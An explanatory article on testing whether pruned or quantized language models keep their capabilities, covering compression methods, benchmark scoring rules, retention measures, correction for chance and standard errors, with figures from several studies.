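# How to test whether a compressed language model has kept its capabilities

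## What compression changes, and what it means to keep a capability

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the network on text. Running such a model takes a lot of computing resources, partly because the computer has to read the weights from memory each time it extends the text. Compression reduces the resources needed, for example by removing weights (pruning) or storing numbers with fewer bits (quantization). The baseline model is the original model, which usually runs in 16-bit precision (BF16 or FP16 format). The compressed model is the same model after compression.

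People compress a model to use it in place of the baseline, so they want to know whether it can still do what the baseline could. Keeping a capability can mean several things, and a compressed model can meet one definition and fail another. This can happen because of how compression changes the model's arithmetic.

### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits *u* into probabilities that add up to one:

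p(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

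Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which is "all" here. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick "the" about one time in three.

### What pruning removes

Pruning removes weights, and sparsity is the share of weights that are zero afterwards. *SpenseGPT* (Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari, 2026) distinguishes three kinds by the pattern of the zeros. Unstructured pruning can remove any single weight, but the scattered zeros bring little speed-up on ordinary hardware. Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns or larger parts, which speeds up the model more reliably but tends to hurt accuracy more without further training. The 2:4 pattern is a compromise in which two of every four consecutive weights must be zero. Recent graphics processors (GPUs) can skip those zeros, for a theoretical speed-up of up to two times.

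Structured pruning can delete a whole layer because each layer adds a correction to its input. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) writes this as x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l). Deleting f_l leaves x_l unchanged, so the next layer still receives an input of the right shape.

A layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, so removing a single weight W_ij changes output *i* by W_ij times input *j*. A small weight on a large input can therefore matter more than a large weight on a small one. The pruning method Wanda ranks weights by this product, using the typical size of each input. SparseGPT, another pruning method, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones. It runs sample text (the calibration data) through each layer to get the layer's inputs X, then looks for a sparse matrix Ŵ that keeps the squared difference between WX and ŴX small.

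The choice of compression method can make a large difference to what a model keeps. Lee and colleagues applied the 2:4 pattern to the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The uncompressed model scored 75.6%, the SparseGPT version 68.9% and the Wanda version 6.7%. Both compressed models had the same sparsity in those layers, so sparsity alone is a poor guide to how much a model has lost.

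### What quantization rounds

Quantization keeps the weights but writes them with fewer bits. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, describe the simplest version, round-to-nearest. Take a group of consecutive weights, find the smallest and the largest, and divide the range between them into equal steps. With *b* bits the step size is

s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

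and each weight moves to the nearest step. Four bits give 16 levels, eight bits give 256. More elaborate methods such as GPTQ use calibration data to adjust the weights so that the rounding errors do less harm.

The levels need not be evenly spaced. The common 4-bit floating-point format has only fifteen distinct values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a ruler with a handful of marks, which a scale factor stretches or shrinks to fit the weights. One very large weight stretches the ruler and leaves few marks for the small ones. For this reason, the MXFP4 format gives each block of 32 values its own scale, and NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16.

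Developers can round three sorts of number:

- Weights, which stay the same whatever the input.
- Activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer and differ for every text. They are harder to round because a few can be up to 100 times larger than the average.
- The KV cache, the stored intermediate results for earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text.

W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. The precision of the KV cache is a separate choice. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes storing the model's main KV cache in 4 bits, which takes nearly half the space of the 8-bit version, but keeping one part at 8 bits because it proved sensitive to rounding.

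A "4-bit model" is rarely 4-bit throughout. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), OpenAI stored only the expert weights of gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Experts are parallel blocks of weights, and the model uses a few of them for each token. OpenAI did not use MXFP4 for the attention layers, the embeddings, the output layer or the router, which chooses the experts.

### How rounding can change an answer

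Suppose a toy model has to choose between answers A and B. Its last layer has two inputs, both equal to 1, so each answer's score is simply the sum of its two weights. Now round every weight to the nearest mark on the 4-bit ruler, with a scale of 1:

| | Weights before | Score before | Weights after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.2 and 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Answer B | 1.3 and 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 and 1.0 | 2.5 |

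Rounding has changed no weight by more than 0.2, but B is now a more likely answer than A. If these are the only two options, the probability of A falls from 52% to 38%. This change loses the compressed model a mark if A is correct and gains it one if B is correct.

The answers swapped places only because their scores were close. If A's second weight were 3.0 instead of 1.0, A would start with a score of 4.2 against 2.1. After rounding it would lead by 4.0 to 2.5, so its probability would drop from 89% to 82% and the answer would stay the same. A test that records only the chosen answer would show no change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a real model, Llama-2-70B, whose answers were more likely to change when the gap in probability between its two best options was small.

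In a real model, compression causes errors in many layers at once, and each layer works on the slightly wrong output of the one before. As a result, pruning and quantization both change nearly every prediction, mostly by very little. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a model's knowledge is spread over its weights, so there is no separate store of arithmetic, for example, that a compression method could leave alone.

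*Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports that compression changes capabilities "unevenly and in no fixed order". At the same setting, the size of the change varied by two orders of magnitude across its twelve models. Testing one model doesn't reliably show which abilities another will lose, so each compressed model needs its own test.

### Three things "kept" can mean

Someone who reports that a compressed model has kept its capabilities may mean that it has the same average score as the original, gives the same answers, or is as useful in open-ended work such as conversation and programming.

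The claim about averages is the most common and the easiest to check, but it depends heavily on which tests are averaged. In *UNICOMP*, Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) used Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. The pruned model kept about 84% of the baseline's score on knowledge tests but about 40% on reasoning tests. Its accuracy on the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. A report covering only the knowledge tests would have left out most of the harm.

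A compressed model can also match the baseline's average score while getting different questions right. Suppose the baseline answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. If compression turns 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, the score is still 70%, but 80 questions are now marked differently. Each of these changes is called a flip. Flips may not matter to someone studying average ability, but the 40 new errors could matter a lot to a company whose customers rely on particular answers.

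Usefulness in open-ended work is harder to define, because a good reply can take many forms. The benchmark average can also fail to show which compressed model is more useful. Kurtić and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B to 4-bit weights with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ. AWQ scored slightly higher on academic benchmarks, at 50.1 points to GPTQ's 49.8, but lower on a mix of chat and programming tasks, at 49.4 to GPTQ's 52.3. The baseline scored 50.8 and 53.7, respectively.

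The same study is unusual in testing all three claims, on Llama-3.1 models of 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. On one group of academic benchmarks, the 4-bit versions kept between 98.7% and nearly 100% of the baseline's average score. The wording of the replies changed much more. The study compared texts written with greedy decoding, using an overlap score that reaches 1 when two texts share all their words. The two larger models averaged about 0.7 and the smallest about 0.62, although scores for similarity of meaning stayed above 0.9. The compressed models showed no clear loss of usefulness on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult chat prompts on which another language model judges the replies. Their confidence intervals overlapped with those of the baseline models.

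Dutta and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion with older models. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marked out of ten. The baseline Llama-2-70B scored 7.43, and all six quantized versions scored lower, between 6.80 and 7.23, even though quantization had barely changed accuracy on the standard benchmarks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all six comparisons share a single baseline score. If that score was high by chance, every compressed model would look worse. Some quantized versions of the 13-billion-weight model beat their baseline, which the researchers attributed to noise in GPT-4's marking. Still, they also read the replies and found that the 4-bit model ignored instructions and made mistakes that the baseline avoided. The two studies suggest that careful quantization can preserve the quality of open-ended replies, but that an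 unchanged benchmark score is not enough to show that it has.

### Capability measures and distance measures

Dutta and colleagues sort the available measurements into two groups. Capability measures, such as accuracy against an answer key, assess how good a model is. Distance measures, such as the share of flips, assess how far the compressed model has moved from the baseline, so they require outputs from both models. KL divergence is another distance measure. It compares the two models' probabilities directly and does not require an answer key.

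Many papers report "retention" or "recovery", the compressed model's score divided by the baseline's. This ratio measures capability because it compares two total scores. It is easily mistaken for a distance measure, which would show how much has stayed the same. Retention is 100% in the example of the 1,000 questions, and it can exceed 100%, as it did for one 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, which recovered 100.3% of the baseline's average.

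Perplexity causes similar confusion. It is a standard score for how well a model predicts a sample of text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the actual tokens)

Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is also an average, so changes to individual token probabilities can cancel out. If compression raises the log-probability of one token by 0.1 and lowers that of another by 0.1, perplexity stays the same even though both predictions have changed.

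Dutta and colleagues argue for adding measures of distance from the baseline, because a compressed model is meant to imitate the baseline, not to be good in some other way. This is persuasive when the compressed model has to fit into a product that people already use. It is less persuasive when the buyer only wants good answers, since a model can move far from its baseline without getting worse. Dutta and colleagues themselves call flips only a warning, which may or may not turn into visible harm. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adds the practical objection that flips often occur even without compression, so a distance from the baseline means little until one knows how much the baseline's own answers vary between runs.

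### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A test of compression should change only the compression. The original and compressed models should be tested with the same questions, prompt, decoding settings, software, hardware, and rule for marking answers.

Published scores for a single uncompressed model show how much these details matter. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Kurtić and colleagues measured 81.4% for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, while von Rad and colleagues measured 53.5%. The first team followed the developer's prompt guidelines and had the model write out its answer, and the second used a different set-up. Neither score is wrong, but comparing results across the two studies would greatly exaggerate the loss from compression. The second team's 4-bit AWQ model scored 53.2%, which is 28 points below the first team's baseline but only 0.3 points below the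 second team's own.

The baseline needs a precise label because it is no longer always a 16-bit model. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* model card lists 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations for the released model, which its developers trained with that rounding in place. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* card has a table comparing the compressed model with a baseline labelled INT4. The table shows how performance changes between two 4-bit formats, so a reader who assumed a 16-bit baseline would misread it.

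The description should also include the compression method's settings, because a poor result for one quantized model may not be due to its number format. Kurtić and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the 405-billion-weight Llama model scored 10 points lower with 8-bit integer quantization than with 8-bit floating point. With better tuning, they cut the gap to 0.7 points.

Ning and colleagues followed good practice by running their baseline, quantized and pruned models on the same type of GPU and with the same serving software, vLLM. They also left out distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, because it changes the architecture, training data and training objective as well as the size, so no one could tell which change had caused a loss.

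The original and compressed models can't always be tested on the same software and hardware. In the tests by Kurtić and colleagues, the largest Llama model ran on 16 GPUs in 16-bit form and on four with 4-bit weights, and the purpose of compressing it was to use fewer GPUs. Moving a model to different hardware can alter some of its answers even when its weights stay the same. Kübler and colleagues therefore treat the baseline as a model together with the software and hardware that run it. When the software or hardware has to differ, the tester can at least run the baseline again under changed conditions and count how many answers change without any compression.

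## Multiple-choice benchmark sweeps

Most claims that a compressed model has kept its capabilities rest on a benchmark sweep. Testers run the baseline and the compressed model on a set of standard tests, average each model's scores, and report the compressed model's average as a percentage of the baseline's. Most of the tests are multiple choice, which *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) attributes to the difficulty of marking free-form answers. Two correct answers can use different words, and the best tools for recognising that they mean the same thing are the language models under test. When the options are fixed in advance, an ordinary program can mark the answers.

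### Choosing the tasks

Sweeps tend to reuse the same few tasks:

| Task | What the model has to choose | Options | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | The answer to an exam question in one of 57 subjects | 4 | 14,042 |
| ARC-Easy | The answer to a school science question | 4 | 2,376 |
| ARC-Challenge | The same, from a harder set | 4 | 1,172 |
| HellaSwag | The most sensible continuation of a short text | 4 | 10,042 |
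| PIQA | The better way to reach an everyday physical goal | 2 | 1,838 |
| WinoGrande | The word that fills a blank | 2 | 1,267 |
| GPQA-Diamond | The answer to a graduate-level science question | 4 | 198 |

GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, are among the newer sets. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploring the Trade-Offs* that the older sets have become too easy and may have leaked into the training data of recent models. A leak matters less when comparing a compressed model with its baseline than when comparing different models, because the compressed model and its baseline had the same training. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) point out in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* that a leak distorts the comparison with the baseline only if compression changes how the model answers memorised questions.

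### Scoring one question

Testers can give a model a multiple-choice question in two ways. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the program checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the program calculates the probability that each option's text comes next. The model generates no text in either format. Testers often begin the prompt with a few solved questions as examples.

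The cloze format requires a score for a whole phrase. This is the log-likelihood, the sum of the log-probabilities of the phrase's tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

ℓ(answer) = Σ_j log P(token_j | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

This example uses the question "Why do people see lightning before they hear thunder?", with invented numbers and one token per word. The baseline gives the five words of the option "Light travels faster than sound" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.016, and its natural logarithm is −4.14. The table gives this logarithm for all four options, both as is and divided by the option's number of characters.

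| Option | Characters | Baseline: total | Baseline: per character | Compressed: total | Compressed: per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light travels faster than sound | 31 | −4.14 | −0.133 | −4.24 | −0.137 |
| Thunder starts later | 20 | −3.73 | −0.187 | −4.42 | −0.221 |
| Clouds block the sound | 22 | −6.50 | −0.296 | −6.50 | −0.296 |
| Ears react slowly | 17 | −7.42 | −0.436 | −7.42 | −0.436 |

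The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. When answers are scored by their totals, the baseline picks "Thunder starts later", which is wrong. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so totals favour short answers. Dividing by length corrects for this, and the baseline then gets the question right.

The compressed model gives the right answer under both rules. A tester who uses totals would record a gain from compression, while one who divides by length would record no change. But compression lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.016 to 0.0144. The apparent gain arises only because the probability of a wrong answer fell by more.

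Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the model assigns to the same answer when the prompt contains no question. This stops common phrases from scoring highest just because they are common. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared four scoring rules on 15 models. Dividing by the number of characters gave the best score for every model on HellaSwag, and subtracting the no-question log-probability was best for every model on OpenBookQA, another science set. No single rule suits every task, and *In Case You Missed It* (2024) describes the choice of rule as partly arbitrary.

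The lettered format avoids the length problem and takes less compute. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), it needs one run of the network per question, while cloze scoring needs one per option, or two per option with the no-question correction. The lettered format can also handle options such as "none of the above", which make no sense in a cloze test.

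Some models choose an answer by its position. Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with fewer than two billion weights on HaluEval, where the model has to pick a correct answer over a made-up one. The smallest model scored 97.5% when the correct answer always came first and 0.5% when it always came second. Four-bit quantization made some of the eight models choose the first option more often and the others less often, a shift that can be mistaken for a change in knowledge.

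For one of these models, SmolLM2-1.7B, the team measured the effect of 4-bit quantization on the same 2,000 questions under four scoring rules:

| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Cloze, log-likelihood divided by length | +9.8 |
| Cloze, total log-likelihood | +0.8 |
| Lettered, original order of options | −13.6 |
| Lettered, average of both orders | −7.3 |

The measured effect of quantization can depend on how a benchmark is scored. Very small models are especially bad at answering by letter, while larger ones often do better that way. Biderman and colleagues found that Mistral-7B scored 50.1% on ARC-Challenge in the cloze format and 72.4% in the lettered one. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, scored 38.0% in the cloze format but only 26.6% in the lettered one, which is close to guessing. A compression test should at least use a format in which the baseline scores well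 above chance, and should state the scoring rule along with the result.

### Averaging the scores

After scoring each question, testers average the scores within each task and then across tasks. Within MMLU, they can average over all questions or over the 57 subjects, and the results differ because the subjects vary in size. Biderman and colleagues consider the average over questions correct and report that the choice changes scores by several percentage points.

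Most sweeps combine task scores with a macro-average, which counts each task equally however many questions it has. One ARC-Challenge question therefore has as much influence as 12 MMLU questions. Small tasks also have larger chance errors, so a macro-average gives the noisiest scores more weight than the tasks' size justifies.

There are two ways to calculate average retention across tasks. Kurtić and colleagues average the compressed model's scores and then divide by the baseline's average. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad and colleagues divide each task's score by the baseline's score on that task and then average the percentages. The results can differ noticeably. In *UNICOMP*, 4-bit GPTQ lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 76.8% to 71.6% on GSM8K, from 30.2% to 19.8% on the harder mathematics set MATH-500, and from 33.3% to 28.3% on GPQA-Diamond. Dividing first gives a retention of 81%. Averaging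 first gives 85%, because the large relative loss on MATH-500 then counts for less.

An average can also hide a large drop in a single skill. Lee and colleagues compressed the 405-billion-weight Llama-3.1 to 4 bits with AWQ and tested it on six difficult tasks. The average score fell from 47.7 to 42.7, mostly because the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 76.2 to 47.5. The other five scores each moved by less than 1.5 points.

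Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, scored six Norwegian models under two set-ups that differed in prompt format, length correction, averaging and a few other details. The two set-ups ranked the models in largely opposite orders. The models differed in their training text and not in compression, but anyone comparing compressed models has to make the same choices about set-up.

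### Allowing for guesses

Retention percentages also give credit for guessing. Suppose compression lowers a model's accuracy on four-option questions from 70% to 60%. The model has kept 60/70, or 86%, of its score. But a model that knew nothing would still get about 25%, so the baseline was only 45 points above chance and the compressed model is 35 points above it. With *g* for the chance level, the share that remains is

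retention above chance = (compressed score − g) / (baseline score − g)

which is 35/45, or 78%.

Correcting for chance makes a large difference to the results of heavily compressed models. When von Rad and colleagues removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda, its MMLU score fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. The model kept 66% of its original score but only 43% of its margin above chance. On GPQA-Diamond, it fell from 33.3% to 23.3%, which is 70% of the original score but slightly below what guessing would achieve.

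Their overall knowledge score averages how much of the baseline's performance a pruned model retains on MMLU, the two ARC sets, HellaSwag and PIQA. Random guessing would score about 43% on this measure, so a reader who takes zero as the bottom of the scale will underestimate how much a pruned model has lost.

Subtracting chance makes the recovery percentage unstable when the baseline is barely better than guessing. Kurtić and colleagues report that an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B recovered 156% of the baseline's score on GPQA. In ordinary accuracy, the score rose from about 27.8% to 29.3%. Because the baseline was less than three points above chance, a change of 1.5 points became a gain of more than half. The team therefore gives more weight to tasks on which the baseline scored above 40 after the correction. Publishing the raw scores and the chance level next to any percentage would be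 safer still.

### What two large sweeps found

Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama-3.1 models in three formats. FP8 stores weights and activations as 8-bit floating-point numbers, INT8 stores both as 8-bit integers, and INT4 stores only the weights in 4 bits. They used two collections of tests from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. V1 contains older tasks such as MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, and V2 contains harder ones, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and advanced mathematics. They tuned their compression settings on V1 and then checked them on V2, which guards against settings that suit only the tests used to choose them.

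| Percentage of the baseline's average | FP8 | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, V1 | 99.3 | 100.3 | 98.7 |
| 8 billion weights, V2 | 101.2 | 101.5 | 96.1 |
| 70 billion weights, V1 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| 70 billion weights, V2 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| 405 billion weights, V1 | 100.1 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| 405 billion weights, V2 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 98.9 |

The researchers describe FP8 as essentially lossless and the two integer formats as slightly worse. The losses look larger on V2 than on V1, partly because only V2 subtracts chance accuracy from its scores. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the models wrote out their answers rather than being scored on log-likelihoods.

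The *UNICOMP* sweep covers more kinds of compression. Von Rad and colleagues tested two pruning, three quantization and two distillation techniques. They used more than 40 datasets, but 30 of these measure reliability, such as safety and fairness, rather than ability. Most of the results come from two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

The table gives the percentage retained by Llama-3.1-8B. The "above chance" column applies the correction from the previous section to the team's five knowledge tasks. Minitron-Width is a distilled model half the size of the original.

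| Method | Knowledge | Knowledge above chance | Multilingual and cultural | Reasoning | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 100 | 100 | 90 | 81 | 89 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 100 | 100 | 96 | 87 | 100 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97 | 95 | 82 | 88 | 96 |
| Minitron-Width | 95 | 91 | 65 | 61 | 45 |
| SparseGPT, half removed | 86 | 75 | 74 | 48 | 88 |
| Wanda, half removed | 84 | 72 | 68 | 40 | 73 |
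| Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 61 | 33 | 52 | 31 | 44 |

The researchers conclude that compression has a "knowledge bias", meaning that it preserves factual recall better than multi-step reasoning, multilingual ability or instruction following. Guessing explains some of the gap for the pruned models, because the knowledge tests are multiple choice and two of the three reasoning tests are not, but it doesn't explain most of it. After correcting for guessing, the first Wanda model still keeps 72% of its knowledge. Its reasoning score falls from 40% to about 10%, because much of that 40% came from GPQA-Diamond, where its below-chance result now counts as negative.

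The evidence on languages is weaker than the column heading suggests, because only half of the score comes from a multilingual version of MMLU. The other half comes from BBQ, a test of social bias. SmoothQuant kept 92% of the baseline's score on multilingual MMLU and 72% on BBQ, so most of its apparent multilingual loss comes from BBQ. The pruned and distilled models did lose a lot on multilingual MMLU. The instruction-following column uses only 300 prompts, too few to separate methods with similar scores.

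The bias was also much smaller in the other model, Qwen-2.5-7B. It kept 90% of its knowledge score and 79% of its reasoning score after Wanda removed half its weights, and it kept 99% of both scores with GPTQ.

### Why the results differ

Three sweeps found that 4-bit quantization does little harm to factual knowledge. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.4 points at INT4 in tests by Kurtić and colleagues and almost nothing in *UNICOMP*. Lee and colleagues, who tested models from 1 to 405 billion weights on 13 datasets, found losses of one to two points. The results for mathematics were less consistent. With 4-bit GPTQ, Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K went from 82.8% to 82.9% in Kurtić and colleagues' tests, but from 76.8% to 71.6% in *UNICOMP*. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it fell from 76.7% to 72.3% with one GPTQ program and to 70.0% with another.

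Tuning is a likely reason. Kurtić and colleagues chose their calibration data carefully and used a version of GPTQ that clips extreme weights to reduce the rounding error, whereas von Rad and colleagues kept the default settings. Kurtić and colleagues also included GSM8K among the tests they tuned on, which may have inflated their score on it. On the advanced mathematics in V2, their model kept 94% of the baseline's score, still far more than the 66% on MATH-500 in *UNICOMP*, though the two tests differ.

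The prompts also differed, so these comparisons can't show how much tuning matters. An experiment in *UNICOMP* gives clearer evidence because it changed only the calibration data. SparseGPT normally uses general web text to decide which weights to remove. When the researchers replaced this with mathematics and science problems, the pruned Llama model's GSM8K score rose from 36.9% to 55.0%, and its MMLU score from 48.3% to 56.9%. The new data included GSM8K training questions, so some of the gain may not carry over to other kinds of reasoning. Even so, part of the knowledge bias seems to come from the usual settings rather than from pruning itself. The researchers suspect that developers have shaped their methods around MMLU and ARC because they normally test on those benchmarks.

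Poor settings can also produce failures that look like limits of a number format. Lee and colleagues reported the 10-point loss from 8-bit integers that Kurtić and colleagues set out to correct. Most of it came from one task, MMLU-Pro, on which the 405-billion-weight model fell from 60.0 to 18.2 after 8-bit compression with SmoothQuant. In the tuned version, it fell only from 59.7 to 58.4. Lee and colleagues' 8-bit GPTQ version of the 70-billion-weight model also scored only 2.8 on GPQA, against 14.0 for the 4-bit version and 16.5 for the baseline. That 8-bit version was probably faulty, since it should not do so much worse than a version with fewer bits.

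Compression also tends to hurt small models more than large ones, so a good result for a large model is poor evidence about a small one. In the same study, 4-bit GPTQ cut the V1 average of the one-billion-weight Llama-3.2 from 47.8 to 37.7, while the 70-billion-weight Llama-3.1 lost about a quarter of a point. *UNICOMP* reports a similar pattern for pruning. Removing half the weights with Wanda cut the GSM8K score of the smallest Qwen-3 model from 41.3% to 4.8%, but that of the 14-billion-weight version only from 89.3% to 79.0%.

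### When a sweep is worth running

Despite these problems, a sweep is a sensible first test. It takes little compute, because the computer scores a few short answers instead of generating pages of text, and it needs no human or AI judge. It also works on models that have not yet learned to follow instructions, which may produce nothing usable in an open-ended test. A sweep requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold, but this is rarely an obstacle because anyone compressing a model already has its weights.

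Abbas and colleagues got identical answers when they repeated a sweep with the same questions processed in the same groups. When they changed the grouping, between 0.8% and 6.4% of answers changed in models compressed with LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method, compared with at most 0.6% in the uncompressed models. Testers should therefore keep both the questions and their grouping fixed.

A sweep's breadth is most useful for finding damage that nobody thought to look for, such as the collapse on MMLU-Pro. This works only if testers look at each task separately, and only for abilities that the sweep covers. Across 17 combinations of model and method, von Rad and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much ability a model kept and how well it preserved its safety, fairness or privacy scores. Seventeen is a small sample, but the correlation for safety was almost exactly zero (−0.04),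 so a good average on MMLU and ARC is no reason to skip a safety test.

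## Error bars for one score and for a difference

Studies that run compressed models on many benchmarks often report drops of a few points as losses from compression. In *UNICOMP*, for example, the GPQA-Diamond score dropped five points after 4-bit GPTQ, which is ten of the test's 198 questions. Whether that is evidence of harm depends on how much the result would have varied if the test had used other questions of the same kind. The standard error measures this variation.

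### The standard error of one score

Give each question a mark of 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* be the chance that it gets a randomly chosen question right. The mark lies 1 − p above its average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

A score is the average of N such marks. If the questions are independent, averaging divides the variance by N, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

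SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

Nobody knows the true p, so testers use the observed score in its place. The error is largest when the score is 50%:

| Test | Questions | Standard error at 50%, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 9.1 | 32% to 68% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 3.6 | 43% to 57% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.5 | 49% to 51% |

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. If we drew many sets of questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

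On the shortest tests, one question changes the score a lot. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, point out that one AIME question counts for 3.3 points, so Qwen3-32B's 6.7-point fall on AIME after SparseGPT pruning is equivalent to two questions.

The formula also describes real benchmark results fairly well. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) tested four models, each in 16-bit and 4-bit form, on five separate samples of 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. For a model with 45% accuracy, the formula predicts that scores on such samples will typically vary by about 5 points. The observed spread was within 1.5 points of the prediction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model, precision and benchmark. Much of the variation that makes a benchmark look unreliable therefore comes from using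 few questions.

### What the error bar refers to

If a model always gives the same answers, its score on a fixed list of questions has no error. The standard error measures how precisely that score estimates the model's accuracy on similar questions beyond the list. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of similar questions, and defines true accuracy as the model's average score over that population.

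*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls accuracy on the fixed list "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population "generalized accuracy". NIST's announcement, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

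Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, the second is not reliably better, because the number right has a standard error of 5 and another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Wang would ignore this error only when the listed questions are all that matter, as in a driving test with published questions. People who compress a model usually care about questions that users have yet to ask, so they need to include this error. Sampling answers at random adds further error, which repeated runs can reduce.

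### Questions that come in groups

The formula holds only if the questions are independent, and in many tests they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong, so 16 questions about one passage provide less information than 16 questions about different passages.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. With s_i for the mark on question *i* and s̄ for the average score, the formula is

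SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/N²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. The product is positive when both marks are above average or both are below it. If the questions in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the positive products add up and the error grows. If the marks are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three tests:

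| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error, in points | Clustered error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

MGSM contains 250 problems, each in ten languages. If the model always got all ten versions of a problem right or all ten wrong, the standard error would be √10, or about 3.2, times as large as for 2,500 independent questions. It was actually 1.9 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions, so the 2,500 questions give about as much information as 700 independent ones.

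Questions on the same subject can form a group too, since a model may do well on law and badly on chemistry. Whether to correct for this depends on the claim. If the claim is about academic knowledge in general, MMLU's 57 subjects are a sample, and the standard error should be clustered by subject. If the claim covers only those 57 subjects, their choice adds no chance error, because another version of the test would have the same ones.

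### Very small tests

The 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent marks approximately follows a normal curve. With few marks, the approximation can give absurd results. For a model that gets 29 of 30 questions right, the interval runs from 90% to 103%. If the model gets all 30 right, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, which wrongly implies that the model can never make a mistake.

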